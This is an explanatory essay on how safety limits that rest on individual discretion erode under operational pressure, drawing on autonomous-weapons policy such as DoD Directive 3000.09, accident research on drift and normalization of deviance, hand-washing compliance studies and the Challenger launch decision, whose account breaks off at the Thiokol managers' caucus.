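# How safety limits that rest on individual discretion erode under operational pressure

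## Limits that depend on one person's judgement

A discretionary limit is a safety restriction that holds only because the person or unit in charge chooses to keep it. For example, an attack drone may have software that can find vehicles on the ground and pick one to strike, but its pilot leaves that function off and chooses the target from the video. No order requires this, and nothing in the drone prevents the pilot from turning the function on.

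Limits that depend on one person's judgement are found wherever people run dangerous equipment, including launch control rooms, artillery and drone units, and companies that build or use AI models. They take almost no effort to set up, and they fit the case at hand because the person deciding can see it. Operational pressure works against them. Deadlines, workload, competition or danger push people to finish the task faster or more cheaply. For example, a drone pilot who picks every target by hand may strike fewer targets in a shift and lose more drones when jamming cuts the video link. Accident researchers use the term "drift into failure" for an organisation's slow movement towards an accident through small steps that each look reasonable, and the pilot's habit of picking targets by hand can erode in the same way.

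A formal rule or a technical lock could set the same limit as one person's judgement. An authority issues a formal rule in writing, and the person on the spot may not change it alone. If headquarters orders pilots to select every target by hand, a pilot can still disobey, but doing so is then an offence. Engineers build a technical lock into equipment or software, and it works whether or not the operator agrees. For example, a lock can prevent a drone from releasing its weapon until someone presses a button.

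Any of these can produce a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve each attack or action before the machine carries it out. The phrase describes the person's role at the moment of attack, but not what keeps the person in that role, which determines how long the arrangement lasts.

The Phalanx is a real case close to the imaginary one. The US Navy has deployed this rapid-fire gun since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track (Michael Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The operator therefore has to choose the mode when there is least time to think. A crew that stays in manual mode longer than its orders demand is keeping a discretionary limit.

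### Four usual forms

A commander may show more restraint than orders require, for instance by refusing air strikes on houses that the law and the rules would allow. Once the commander puts the refusal into a written order, it binds every soldier below as a formal rule, but it still depends on the commander's discretion. The commander can quickly cancel it, and a successor does not have to renew it.

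When designers choose to leave a function out, the limit depends on their own restraint. A drone that ships without automatic target selection restricts its pilot as firmly as one with the function locked, but the manufacturer might reverse that product decision across the whole fleet with a software update.

Expert advice to stop is weaker than it looks from outside. An engineer who recommends against a launch, or a tester who wants another month to test an AI model, often has no veto. The advice becomes a limit only if a manager accepts it, and that manager is usually responsible for meeting the deadline.

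No one person is in charge of a unit's custom, such as the human approval that Ukrainian drone pilots keep before a strike. Newcomers learn it by watching, so it can outlast any individual, unlike a limit that depends on one officer's conscience. But it can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

### Precise rules and open standards

Written limits vary in how much judgement they leave to the person applying them. A pilot needs only a map and a measurement to follow a precise rule such as "No strike within 500 metres of a hospital". Under a standard such as "Use appropriate care near hospitals", the pilot has to work out what care is needed in the situation.

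In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. He distinguished them by timing. An authority setting a precise rule works out what people may do before they act, whereas under a standard somebody, typically a court, works it out afterwards, and until then people have to predict the answer. He contrasted, for example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

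The timing determines who does the work. A precise rule takes a lot of work to write, because the authority must study blast, accuracy and the layout of towns before it settles on a number. A standard is easy to write but harder to use, because every pilot and every later investigator has to repeat some of that study. Which one takes less work overall depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose planners need 100 hours to fix the distance for a rule and 4 hours to draft a standard, and a pilot then needs 1 minute to apply the rule or 13 minutes to apply the standard. The rule takes 96 more hours to write and saves 12 minutes at each use, so it saves time overall after 480 strikes. For a situation that comes up twice in a war, the standard is the better choice.

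Kaplow also argued that a precise rule can bring people's conduct closer to what the lawmaker wanted, because people who find a standard hard to interpret may guess what it requires. He rejected the common complaint that rules are crude by nature. An authority can write a rule in as much detail as it likes, with one distance for a heavy bomb and another for a small drone.

A unit under pressure has to interpret a standard at the worst moment. A pilot with a failing video link does not have thirteen minutes to think. Kaplow's analysis also includes an adjudicator who eventually decides what the standard requires. If nobody reviews the strike, "appropriate care" means whatever the pilot took it to mean, and the written limit is left to the pilot's discretion.

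### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), relies largely on individual judgement. It requires engineers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who use the weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and their rules of engagement. The directive's glossary defines seventeen terms but does not define appropriate levels of judgement.

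The directive also never uses the words "human in the loop". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, confirms that the omission was intentional. He thinks the phrase implies continuous supervision of individual weapons, which even conventional munitions do not have. The US government did adopt the stricter wording in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which Horowitz cites as the exception. The review commits to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

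The directive's nearest category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still time the shot or guide the weapon through the last stretch of the attack. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

The directive is precise about procedure. Most weapons that can operate autonomously need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming weapons, such as the Phalanx. The US military would need approval to field the drone in the opening example, even if its pilots never let the software select targets, because a weapon with that option counts as autonomous. Commanders would then have to keep to the approved uses, but the directive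 contains no test for when, within those uses, a pilot should let the software choose.

Informed readers disagree about how much the standard requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. He considers the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to launch sufficient judgement. The text gives the override reading some support, because the directive incorporates the department's ethical principles, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But because the standard accommodates both readings, much is left to the judgement of whoever applies it.

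American officials defend this openness as deliberate. According to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2026 rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, while more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control or of judgement and control. The US argues that no single threshold can suit every weapon and mission. A defensive system shooting down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it searches for a target) over a crowded city. This argument is close to Kaplow's case for standards, which is strongest where situations differ widely and weaker for a decision that a drone unit makes many times a day.

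British and NATO policies use open wording like the Pentagon's. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's. Legislation might not be more precise. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not detail what that judgement would look like.

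Horowitz also reports that senior defence leaders sometimes cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and that many people inside the Pentagon used to believe the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether. He regards these myths as obstacles to useful weapons, but they also serve as a safety limit. Officials who hold back because of a rule they have misremembered are using their own discretion while believing they are bound by a formal rule, and their restraint may last only until somebody checks the text.

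The key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has been stable so far. It was already in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the 2023 version revised the policy without radically changing it. In May 2025, Horowitz described that version as still in force. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security, a law and policy site, still described the update as pending in July, and no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026.

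### Rules of engagement

The directive refers operators to their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, draw up the standing rules and the Secretary of Defense approves them. Regional commanders add measures for particular operations. Commanders below them may tighten the rules for their own troops but not loosen them.

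In 1986 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger issued peacetime rules of engagement for US forces, building on earlier rules for forces at sea. The Standing Rules of Engagement replaced them in October 1994. The new title dropped the word "peacetime", and the rules covered prolonged conflicts as well as routine patrols. Revised editions followed in 2000 and 2005.

All these versions have kept a unit's right of self-defence, and the standing rules also make it an obligation. Mission-specific restrictions do not remove it. A commander may use force in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means the threat of imminent force. That definition sets no distance, speed or time at which an approaching speedboat becomes a threat, so the officer on the bridge has to decide from the radar and the lookouts' reports.

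A formal rule on when to fire still depends on a standard that officers have to interpret, and they can interpret it more or less strictly. One officer may hold fire longer than the rules require, while another may see hostile intent in a vessel that a more patient colleague would have taken for a fishing boat. If both judged reasonably on what they knew, neither has broken a rule, so a unit could become quicker to fire without any change in its orders.

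### Telling erosion from revision

Limits also change for good reasons, such as when software improves, an enemy adapts, or a precaution turns out to protect nobody. A change counts as a justified revision if someone with the authority to make it examined the risk, decided on the change and recorded it, and as erosion if it happened without those steps.

Suppose the drone pilot starts letting the software choose targets on foggy days, then on busy days, then always. Nobody decided to make this change, recorded when it happened, or checked how often the software mistakes a tractor for a howitzer. The limit has eroded. The squadron would have revised the limit if it had measured the software's errors against its pilots' errors and then issued an order allowing its use. This distinction holds whether or not the change later proves to be a mistake.

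The 2026 instruction to update Directive 3000.09 passes most of this test. The president decided on it and the White House published it. It is less clear whether anyone examined the risk. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued that the 90-day deadline and the stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" raised serious questions about whether the analysis was sufficient. His questions included how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons.

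There is a case for revising the directive quickly. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande endorse the yearly review and argue that indefinite caution has drawbacks too, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. They also propose extending the directive to the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. That revision would make the directive broader, so updating it need not loosen the limit.

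Two provisions of the 2023 text are harder to classify. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review. Unlike erosion, a waiver is a decision by an identifiable official, but it still removes an examination of risk. Under the other provision, an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures make it "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Many small updates could together change a weapon considerably without any one of them requiring a new review. The department does require further testing after such changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work.

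The test is difficult even to apply to a purely discretionary limit, because nobody wrote the limit down when it began. To compare past and present practice, an investigator has to reconstruct the old habit from logs, messages and the recollections of people who may have reasons to remember it as stricter than it was.

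## How safety limits drift, in theory and in measurement

Most of the theory of how safety habits erode comes from research on industrial accidents. Investigators of ferry sinkings, plant explosions and air crashes often traced the disaster to many people who had each saved a little time or money, sometimes over several years, rather than to one reckless decision. Eventually an ordinary slip was enough to cause the disaster.

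### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if the point crosses the boundary of economic failure, and staff cannot keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, the work itself goes wrong, and the result may be an accident if nobody can reverse the step.

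The point moves because instructions never settle every detail. Staff decide how long to spend on a check and what to do when two jobs conflict, and they try out variations as conditions change. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Random movement alone would not shift the work in any consistent direction, but managers reward whatever saves money, and staff soon discover what saves effort. Both pressures push the work away from the economic and workload boundaries, and so towards the boundary of acceptable performance.

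The drone pilot who picks every target by hand is under both pressures, because letting the software choose saves effort and may raise the squadron's strike count the same day. Picking by hand brings no comparable reward, because nobody can identify the wrong strikes it prevented.

Backup protections make drift hard to notice. Designers of hazardous systems usually add several defences, so when one lapses, nothing happens, and the person who let it lapse sees no reason to restore it. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also comes to depend on shortcuts that other people have taken. For example, a pilot may rely on an analyst to catch the software's mistakes, while the analyst, having seen few, no longer watches every video.

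One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes added equipment, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, time pressure from management and a change in the docking procedure. People in different departments and companies made these decisions at different times, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently and unable to see the whole. Rasmussen argued that preventing the final slip in such a case would probably only delay the accident until another slip triggered it.

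Rasmussen doubted some of the obvious remedies. If engineers widen the margin between normal work and disaster, people may use up the extra room by working faster. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only while it lasts. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise coping with it.

The claim about margins is open to dispute. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker applied the model to software, writing as an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business. He noted that road safety has improved significantly since researchers first argued that drivers cancel out safety improvements, and that skiers do not appear to take significantly more risks when wearing helmets.

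Rasmussen's preferred remedy is hard to apply to a discretionary limit. Such a limit exists only in the judgement of the person keeping it, so colleagues cannot tell when the work is getting close to it.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

Rasmussen explained the direction of drift but said less about how it looks to the people involved. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that question in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning. According to the safety course page *Rasmussen and practical drift*, she showed that NASA staff had grown so used to an unplanned fault that they no longer considered it deviant, although it far exceeded their own basic safety rules.

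Vaughan adds that the standard of comparison moves along with the practice. Suppose the drone squadron lets the software pick targets on one foggy day, after some argument. The next time, the pilots compare conditions with that day rather than with their original habit, so a light haze seems close enough to fog. If a commander then asks whether anyone is ignoring the limit, the pilots may honestly answer no.

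In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational theorist Scott Snook examines how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. He defines practical drift as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the procedure to its own job, and the adaptation gains authority because people repeat it and nothing goes wrong. Other units still assume that everyone follows the written version. The mismatch does no harm while the units work apart, but it can be fatal when they suddenly have to rely on each other. A discretionary limit has no written version for outsiders to consult, so they have to guess.

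In *Why we need new accident models*, the human-factors researcher Sidney Dekker combined these ideas into a general account of drift into failure. According to Dekker, the earlier researchers agree that accidents grow out of normal work by normal people, and that an organisation trying to stay both safe and in business moves towards danger in small steps. Each step that seems to succeed becomes the starting point for the next.

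Dekker also stressed that people get much better feedback about efficiency than about safety. An airline can measure an early arrival and benefit from it immediately. The safety the crew gave up to arrive early is much harder to measure, and if the aircraft lands normally, people conclude that the decision was safe.

Incident reports may not correct that impression. Staff report what strikes them as unusual, so once a departure becomes routine they stop reporting it. A safety office that counts incidents could therefore see a steady or improving record while practice moves towards an accident. Dekker thinks this is a particular problem in very safe industries such as Western commercial aviation, where he argues that accidents follow ordinary work rather than a series of reported incidents.

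### Good decisions that add up to a bad policy

The accident researchers describe people who misjudge a risk or fail to see it. A limit can also erode when the person in charge judges every case correctly. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why formally in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on government policy.

One of their examples is houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there and may announce that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses are built, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government pays. Builders foresee this and build anyway. The government acts sensibly at each moment but still gets an outcome it wanted to avoid.

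A simplified version of their model shows where the loss comes from. Let S(x, p) measure how well things turn out, where p is the later policy and x = X(p) is what people do beforehand because they expect that policy. Someone who decides case by case takes x as given and chooses the p at which ∂S/∂p = 0. The best plan made in advance satisfies a different condition:

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dX/dp) = 0

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour. A person deciding on the day leaves it out because no decision can change past behaviour.

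The same thing could happen in a drone squadron, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the safety limit is that pilots pick targets by hand, which takes six pilots per shift, while four are enough if the software chooses. Posting the two extra pilots counts as a loss of 2. If only four turn up and the commander keeps to the limit, troops on the ground go without support, a loss of 10. If the commander lets the software choose, the expected loss from mistaken strikes is 4, so the commander of a short-handed shift is right to relax the limit. But the staff officers who plan the shifts know this, so they post only four pilots, and every shift has an expected loss of 4. If the commander could not relax the limit, the planners would have to choose between a loss of 2 and a loss of 10. They would post six pilots, and the software would never choose a target.

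A binding rule can sometimes be worse than discretion. Suppose that on some shifts two of the six pilots fall ill, and the rule leaves troops without support, which carries the full penalty of 10. The rule still has the lower total penalty if this happens on fewer than one shift in five. A rule that the commander could easily waive would bring back the original problem, because the planners would count on the waiver.

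Kydland and Prescott's argument applies only where other people plan around the decision-maker's likely choice, so it does not cover a pilot whose habit nobody else knows about. It also does not require the limit to erode in small steps. The limit can collapse at once if planners work out on the first day that the commander will give in.

### What a clean record proves

Drift theorists blame much of the drift on success, because people who take a shortcut and see no harm conclude that it is safe. But a short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 uses on average, and that each use is independent. The chance of using it 100 times without an accident is 0.999 to the power of 100, so about 90% of teams that used it that often would have had no accidents.

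If 50 such teams in an organisation each use the shortcut 100 times, they use it 5,000 times in total, and the chance of at least one accident is above 99%. Headquarters should therefore expect an accident if it lets all of them use the shortcut, even though each team's own experience supports using it.

As a second illustration, suppose a team has 100 clean uses. If the risk were 3% per use, a run like that would still happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3%. That is 30 times the true risk of 1 in 1,000. The team would need about 3,000 clean uses to bring the bound down to the true risk.

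A limit can also disappear without anyone taking a shortcut, if staff don't teach it to newcomers. Suppose a unit's custom has a 90% chance of surviving each change of staff. If the unit rotates its people twice a year, the custom has a 53% chance of lasting three years, or six changes. If a heavy workload leaves less time to teach newcomers and the chance of surviving each change falls to 80%, the chance of lasting three years falls to 26%.

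Experiments suggest that people take too much reassurance from near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to act differently after a near miss.

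Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Dillon and Tinsley's companion material shows that in one of them, all participants received data about possible failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

Some of that reaction could be reasonable, since a clean record justifies a somewhat lower estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments support one part of the theory, that a lucky escape leads to a bolder decision, but they do not follow a group through years of such decisions.

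The effect also depends on how people describe the near miss. In *Close encounters*, an article about natural disasters, Dillon reports that people prepare less for the next hazard if they see a near miss as a disaster they avoided. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this. A drone squadron might keep its habit longer if its log reads "software nearly selected an ambulance" rather than "no damage".

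The same problem may affect an entire airline. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied how airlines learn from near misses. According to a summary of their reasoning by Georgetown McDonough, the business school where Dillon and Tinsley work, success tends to make decision-makers complacent because they turn current practice into routine and search less for improvements.

### Hand-washing as a test

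Hand-washing in hospitals provides some of the best measurements of how pressure affects a safety practice. It takes only seconds, staff must decide whether to do it many times a day, and they can rarely trace an infection to one missed wash. Hospitals require it, so it isn't purely discretionary, but when nobody is checking, each wash depends on the caregiver.

In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. They estimated that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. In the raw averages, compliance dropped from about 43% in the first hour to 35% in the last.

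Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift study finds* reports that devices on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read electronic badges that the caregivers wore. The researchers therefore did not have to rely on staff to report their own hand washing. About two-thirds of the caregivers were nurses, and only 4% were physicians.

Compliance fell further on busier shifts. It recovered after longer breaks between shifts, especially among people whose compliance was low at the end of the previous shift. Both the fall and the recovery were larger for people who had worked more hours in the preceding week. Dai and colleagues had expected this pattern from theories of fatigue, and it fits Rasmussen's claim that people under load move towards less effort. However, a habit that recovers with rest has not drifted in Vaughan's sense, because the staff have not changed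 their idea of what is normal.

The relation between workload and compliance may be nonlinear. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* drew on 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene in an intensive-care dataset. Compliance stayed roughly stable until workload approached 30 occasions an hour, then fell significantly. If other safety habits behave the same way, a trial in a quiet month would reveal little about how well a limit will hold in a crisis.

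Changes over years come closer to what the drift theorists describe than changes over hours. Bradley Staats, Dai and two other researchers studied hospitals that introduced electronic monitoring of individual staff. WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports a sample of more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals. Hand-washing compliance rose at first, then gradually declined over three and a half years. Units that had washed more before the monitoring began gained more from it.

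Some units later switched the monitoring off, and their compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Staats and his colleagues described this as surprising. Perhaps staff had come to see washing as something they did for the monitor, and their own habit had weakened. If so, a supervisor who briefly enforces a discretionary limit and then loses interest could leave it weaker than before.

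Fear can also sustain a safety practice for a while. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that compliance at one hospital fell from 90.27% to 82.56%, while hospital-acquired infections increased significantly. The researchers suggest that staff had washed their hands partly to protect themselves and worried less as news coverage faded. Because the study compares a single hospital over time, it cannot rule out other causes. But the result is consistent with Rasmussen's view that a safety campaign works only while it continues, and with Brooker's observation that an accident's influence fades with time.

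### Simulating and tracking drift

Researchers have also turned Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of how quantities such as workload and safety margin affect one another over time. In simulations published online in 2021, pressure to perform better shifted what the organisation regarded as acceptable and pushed it into operating with a very high risk of catastrophe. The model reproduced, in a variety of scenarios, the behaviour Rasmussen had described. This shows that his assumptions are consistent and produce drift, but it is not independent evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the researchers built those assumptions into the model.

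*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes an attempt to detect drift as it happens in software, where computers already record most activity. Krasnovsky built a tool that tracks how close a program is to its operating limits and which way it is moving. The main test involved retries. When a request from one program to another fails, the first program can try again, which may succeed but adds to the load. Engineers therefore limit the share of attempts that may be retries.

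Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration web application with deliberately introduced faults. At the moment of comparison, 20 out of 120 attempts were retries in each of two runs, well under the limit of 50%. The two runs looked identical by this figure, but the share had been falling in one and rising in the other. When Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20%, the tool showed that the limit had moved much closer while the program's behaviour had stayed the same. It could therefore distinguish a revised limit from a change in practice, which investigators struggle to do when nobody wrote the original limit down.

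The tool does not measure organisational pressure, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing these limits leads to a breakdown in service. The tool also needs a declared limit and a log of what happened. A drone squadron could provide both by writing down its customary limit and recording who or what chose each target. The commander could then see the software choosing a growing share of targets before that became normal practice.

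### Objections to the theory

Drift is much easier to see after an accident than before one. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick every departure from procedure out of the records and connect them into a path. In a book passage quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, Dekker himself suggests that as many departures may come before safe outcomes as before accidents. If so, the departures found before an accident prove little until somebody also counts those in organisations that did not have one.

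Dated records partly resolve this objection. When an airline lengthens the interval between maintenance checks in several steps, as Alaska Airlines did before a worn jackscrew brought down one of its aircraft in 2000, the documents show the direction of change whether or not a crash follows. The hospital researchers avoided hindsight by measuring behaviour as it happened, and they did not choose the hospitals because of a disaster. But neither kind of record shows how often drift ends in an accident. To find that out, researchers would have to follow many organisations from the start, including those where nothing went wrong.

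Critics can also object that the theory is hard to refute. If an accident happens, supporters can attribute it to drift; if none happens, they can say the organisation has not yet reached the boundary. Rasmussen's model also allows for practice that doesn't drift, because safety campaigns may offset the pressure to save money and effort. The model therefore risks fitting any outcome without predicting which one will occur.

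The theory of drift can be tested if researchers turn it into claims that could fail. They have to state the limit in advance, measure the pressure separately from the behaviour, and predict which way practice will move. Dai and colleagues did this for workload within a shift, and their data could have shown no decline. Krasnovsky's tool requires a stated limit for the same reason. The broader claim, that organisations under cost pressure generally move towards accidents over the years, has not had a comparable test, so it is more useful as a guide to what to watch than as a forecast.

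Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, disputes the assumption that departures from procedure are dangerous. In a passage on the same course page, he argues that varying performance usually produces "a drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Procedures cannot cover every situation, and staff who adapt them often prevent accidents that following them literally would cause.

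Rasmussen would have agreed with much of this. He wrote that people practically never follow rules exactly, that operators' violations often make sense given their workload and time constraints, and that civil servants can strike simply by working to rule. He worried instead about movement towards a boundary that nobody can see and that people can approach without breaking any rule. The course page replies similarly that drift also includes changes in people's priorities and in how they perceive risk.

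Whether adaptation succeeds or fails depends largely on how quickly people find out they were wrong. Hollnagel's optimism suits problems that occur often and are noticed immediately. A drone pilot will soon notice if the software loses its targets in fog, and can adjust. But if the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one once in 1,000 strikes, the pilot may finish a tour without encountering the error, and may not recognise it on the video if it does happen.

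## Engineers' advice without a written rule before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. They had no written temperature limit to cite, so the limit rested on the discretion of Thiokol's managers, who withdrew the recommendation the same night.

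Much of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The main participants testified before it within weeks of the accident.

### Why cold mattered

Crews assembled each booster at the launch site by stacking steel segments filled with solid fuel. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick ran around this "field joint" to keep the burning gas in. As pressure rose at ignition, the gas had to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel surfaces to seal it. The secondary ring was a backup.

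The same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, which was fully open about 600 milliseconds after ignition. A ring squashed in its groove had to spring back fast enough to follow the moving steel, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The Commission found that a ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times more responsive than one at 30°F (−1°C). Thiokol had seen the effect in its tests in 1985, when a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal and one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F the ring had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

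If the primary ring sealed slowly, the secondary ring was also less likely to work as a backup. Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal during the first 170 milliseconds but gave it only a slight chance of sealing after 330, because by then the joint had opened too far. NASA had acknowledged the weakness in December 1982, when it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle.

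### Damage accepted flight by flight

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but inspectors found damage to field joints after seven of the 24 flights before Challenger's last.

| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage to field joints |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Erosion of a primary ring |
| February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion of a primary ring |
| April 1984 | 63°F (17°C) | Signs of heat on a primary ring |
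| August 1984 | 70°F (21°C) | Erosion of a primary ring |
| January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Erosion and soot past the primary ring in two joints, heat on a secondary ring |
| October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Soot past the primary ring in two joints |
| January 1986 | 58°F (14°C) | Erosion of a primary ring |

Nobody raised the 1981 damage in the readiness reviews for the next flight. After the February 1984 launch, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA's top-level review accepted that margin of about 5% and approved the next flight. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol told Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, that low temperature had made leakage past the ring more likely, but called the condition undesirable but acceptable.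 Temperature did not appear on the chart that reached the top-level review.

The calculation failed in April 1985, when a primary ring in a different joint, at a booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal block that applied until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The Commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, who apparently never learned of this one. The constraint was a formal rule, but it worked like a discretionary limit because the manager it restrained could lift it himself.

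The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight.

The flight records contained evidence that cold increased the risk of joint damage. Every flight with joints at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA had introduced a stronger leak test before all four cold flights, and the holes it blew in the protective putty could explain part of the difference. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be about 1 in 90. This slightly overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the line between cold and warm after the accident. Neither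 NASA nor Thiokol had compared cold and warm flights this way before the launch. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the damaged flights, which showed no obvious pattern.

### The teleconference of 27 January

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA aimed for the next morning. Mulloy's staff checked the boosters' written temperature limits, which covered the recovery batteries and some fuel modules, and he reported no obstacle to launching. He later testified that nobody discussed the O-rings at that point.

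In Utah, Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast that afternoon and became alarmed. They first raised their concerns with NASA in a call at 5:45 pm Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood them to want a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed study and decided not to take the matter higher.

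The main teleconference, which began at 8:45 pm, linked Utah with Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would slow the O-rings, and described the jet-black soot he had seen after the launch at 53°F. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice.

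Mulloy answered that the data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the joint. He told the Commission that he had also objected to setting a new launch criterion "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights, and had said that a 53°F minimum might mean waiting until April. He could not remember when that evening he had said this, and he doubted that the Thiokol staff in Utah had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

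At about 10:30 pm Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, until both saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the decision among themselves.

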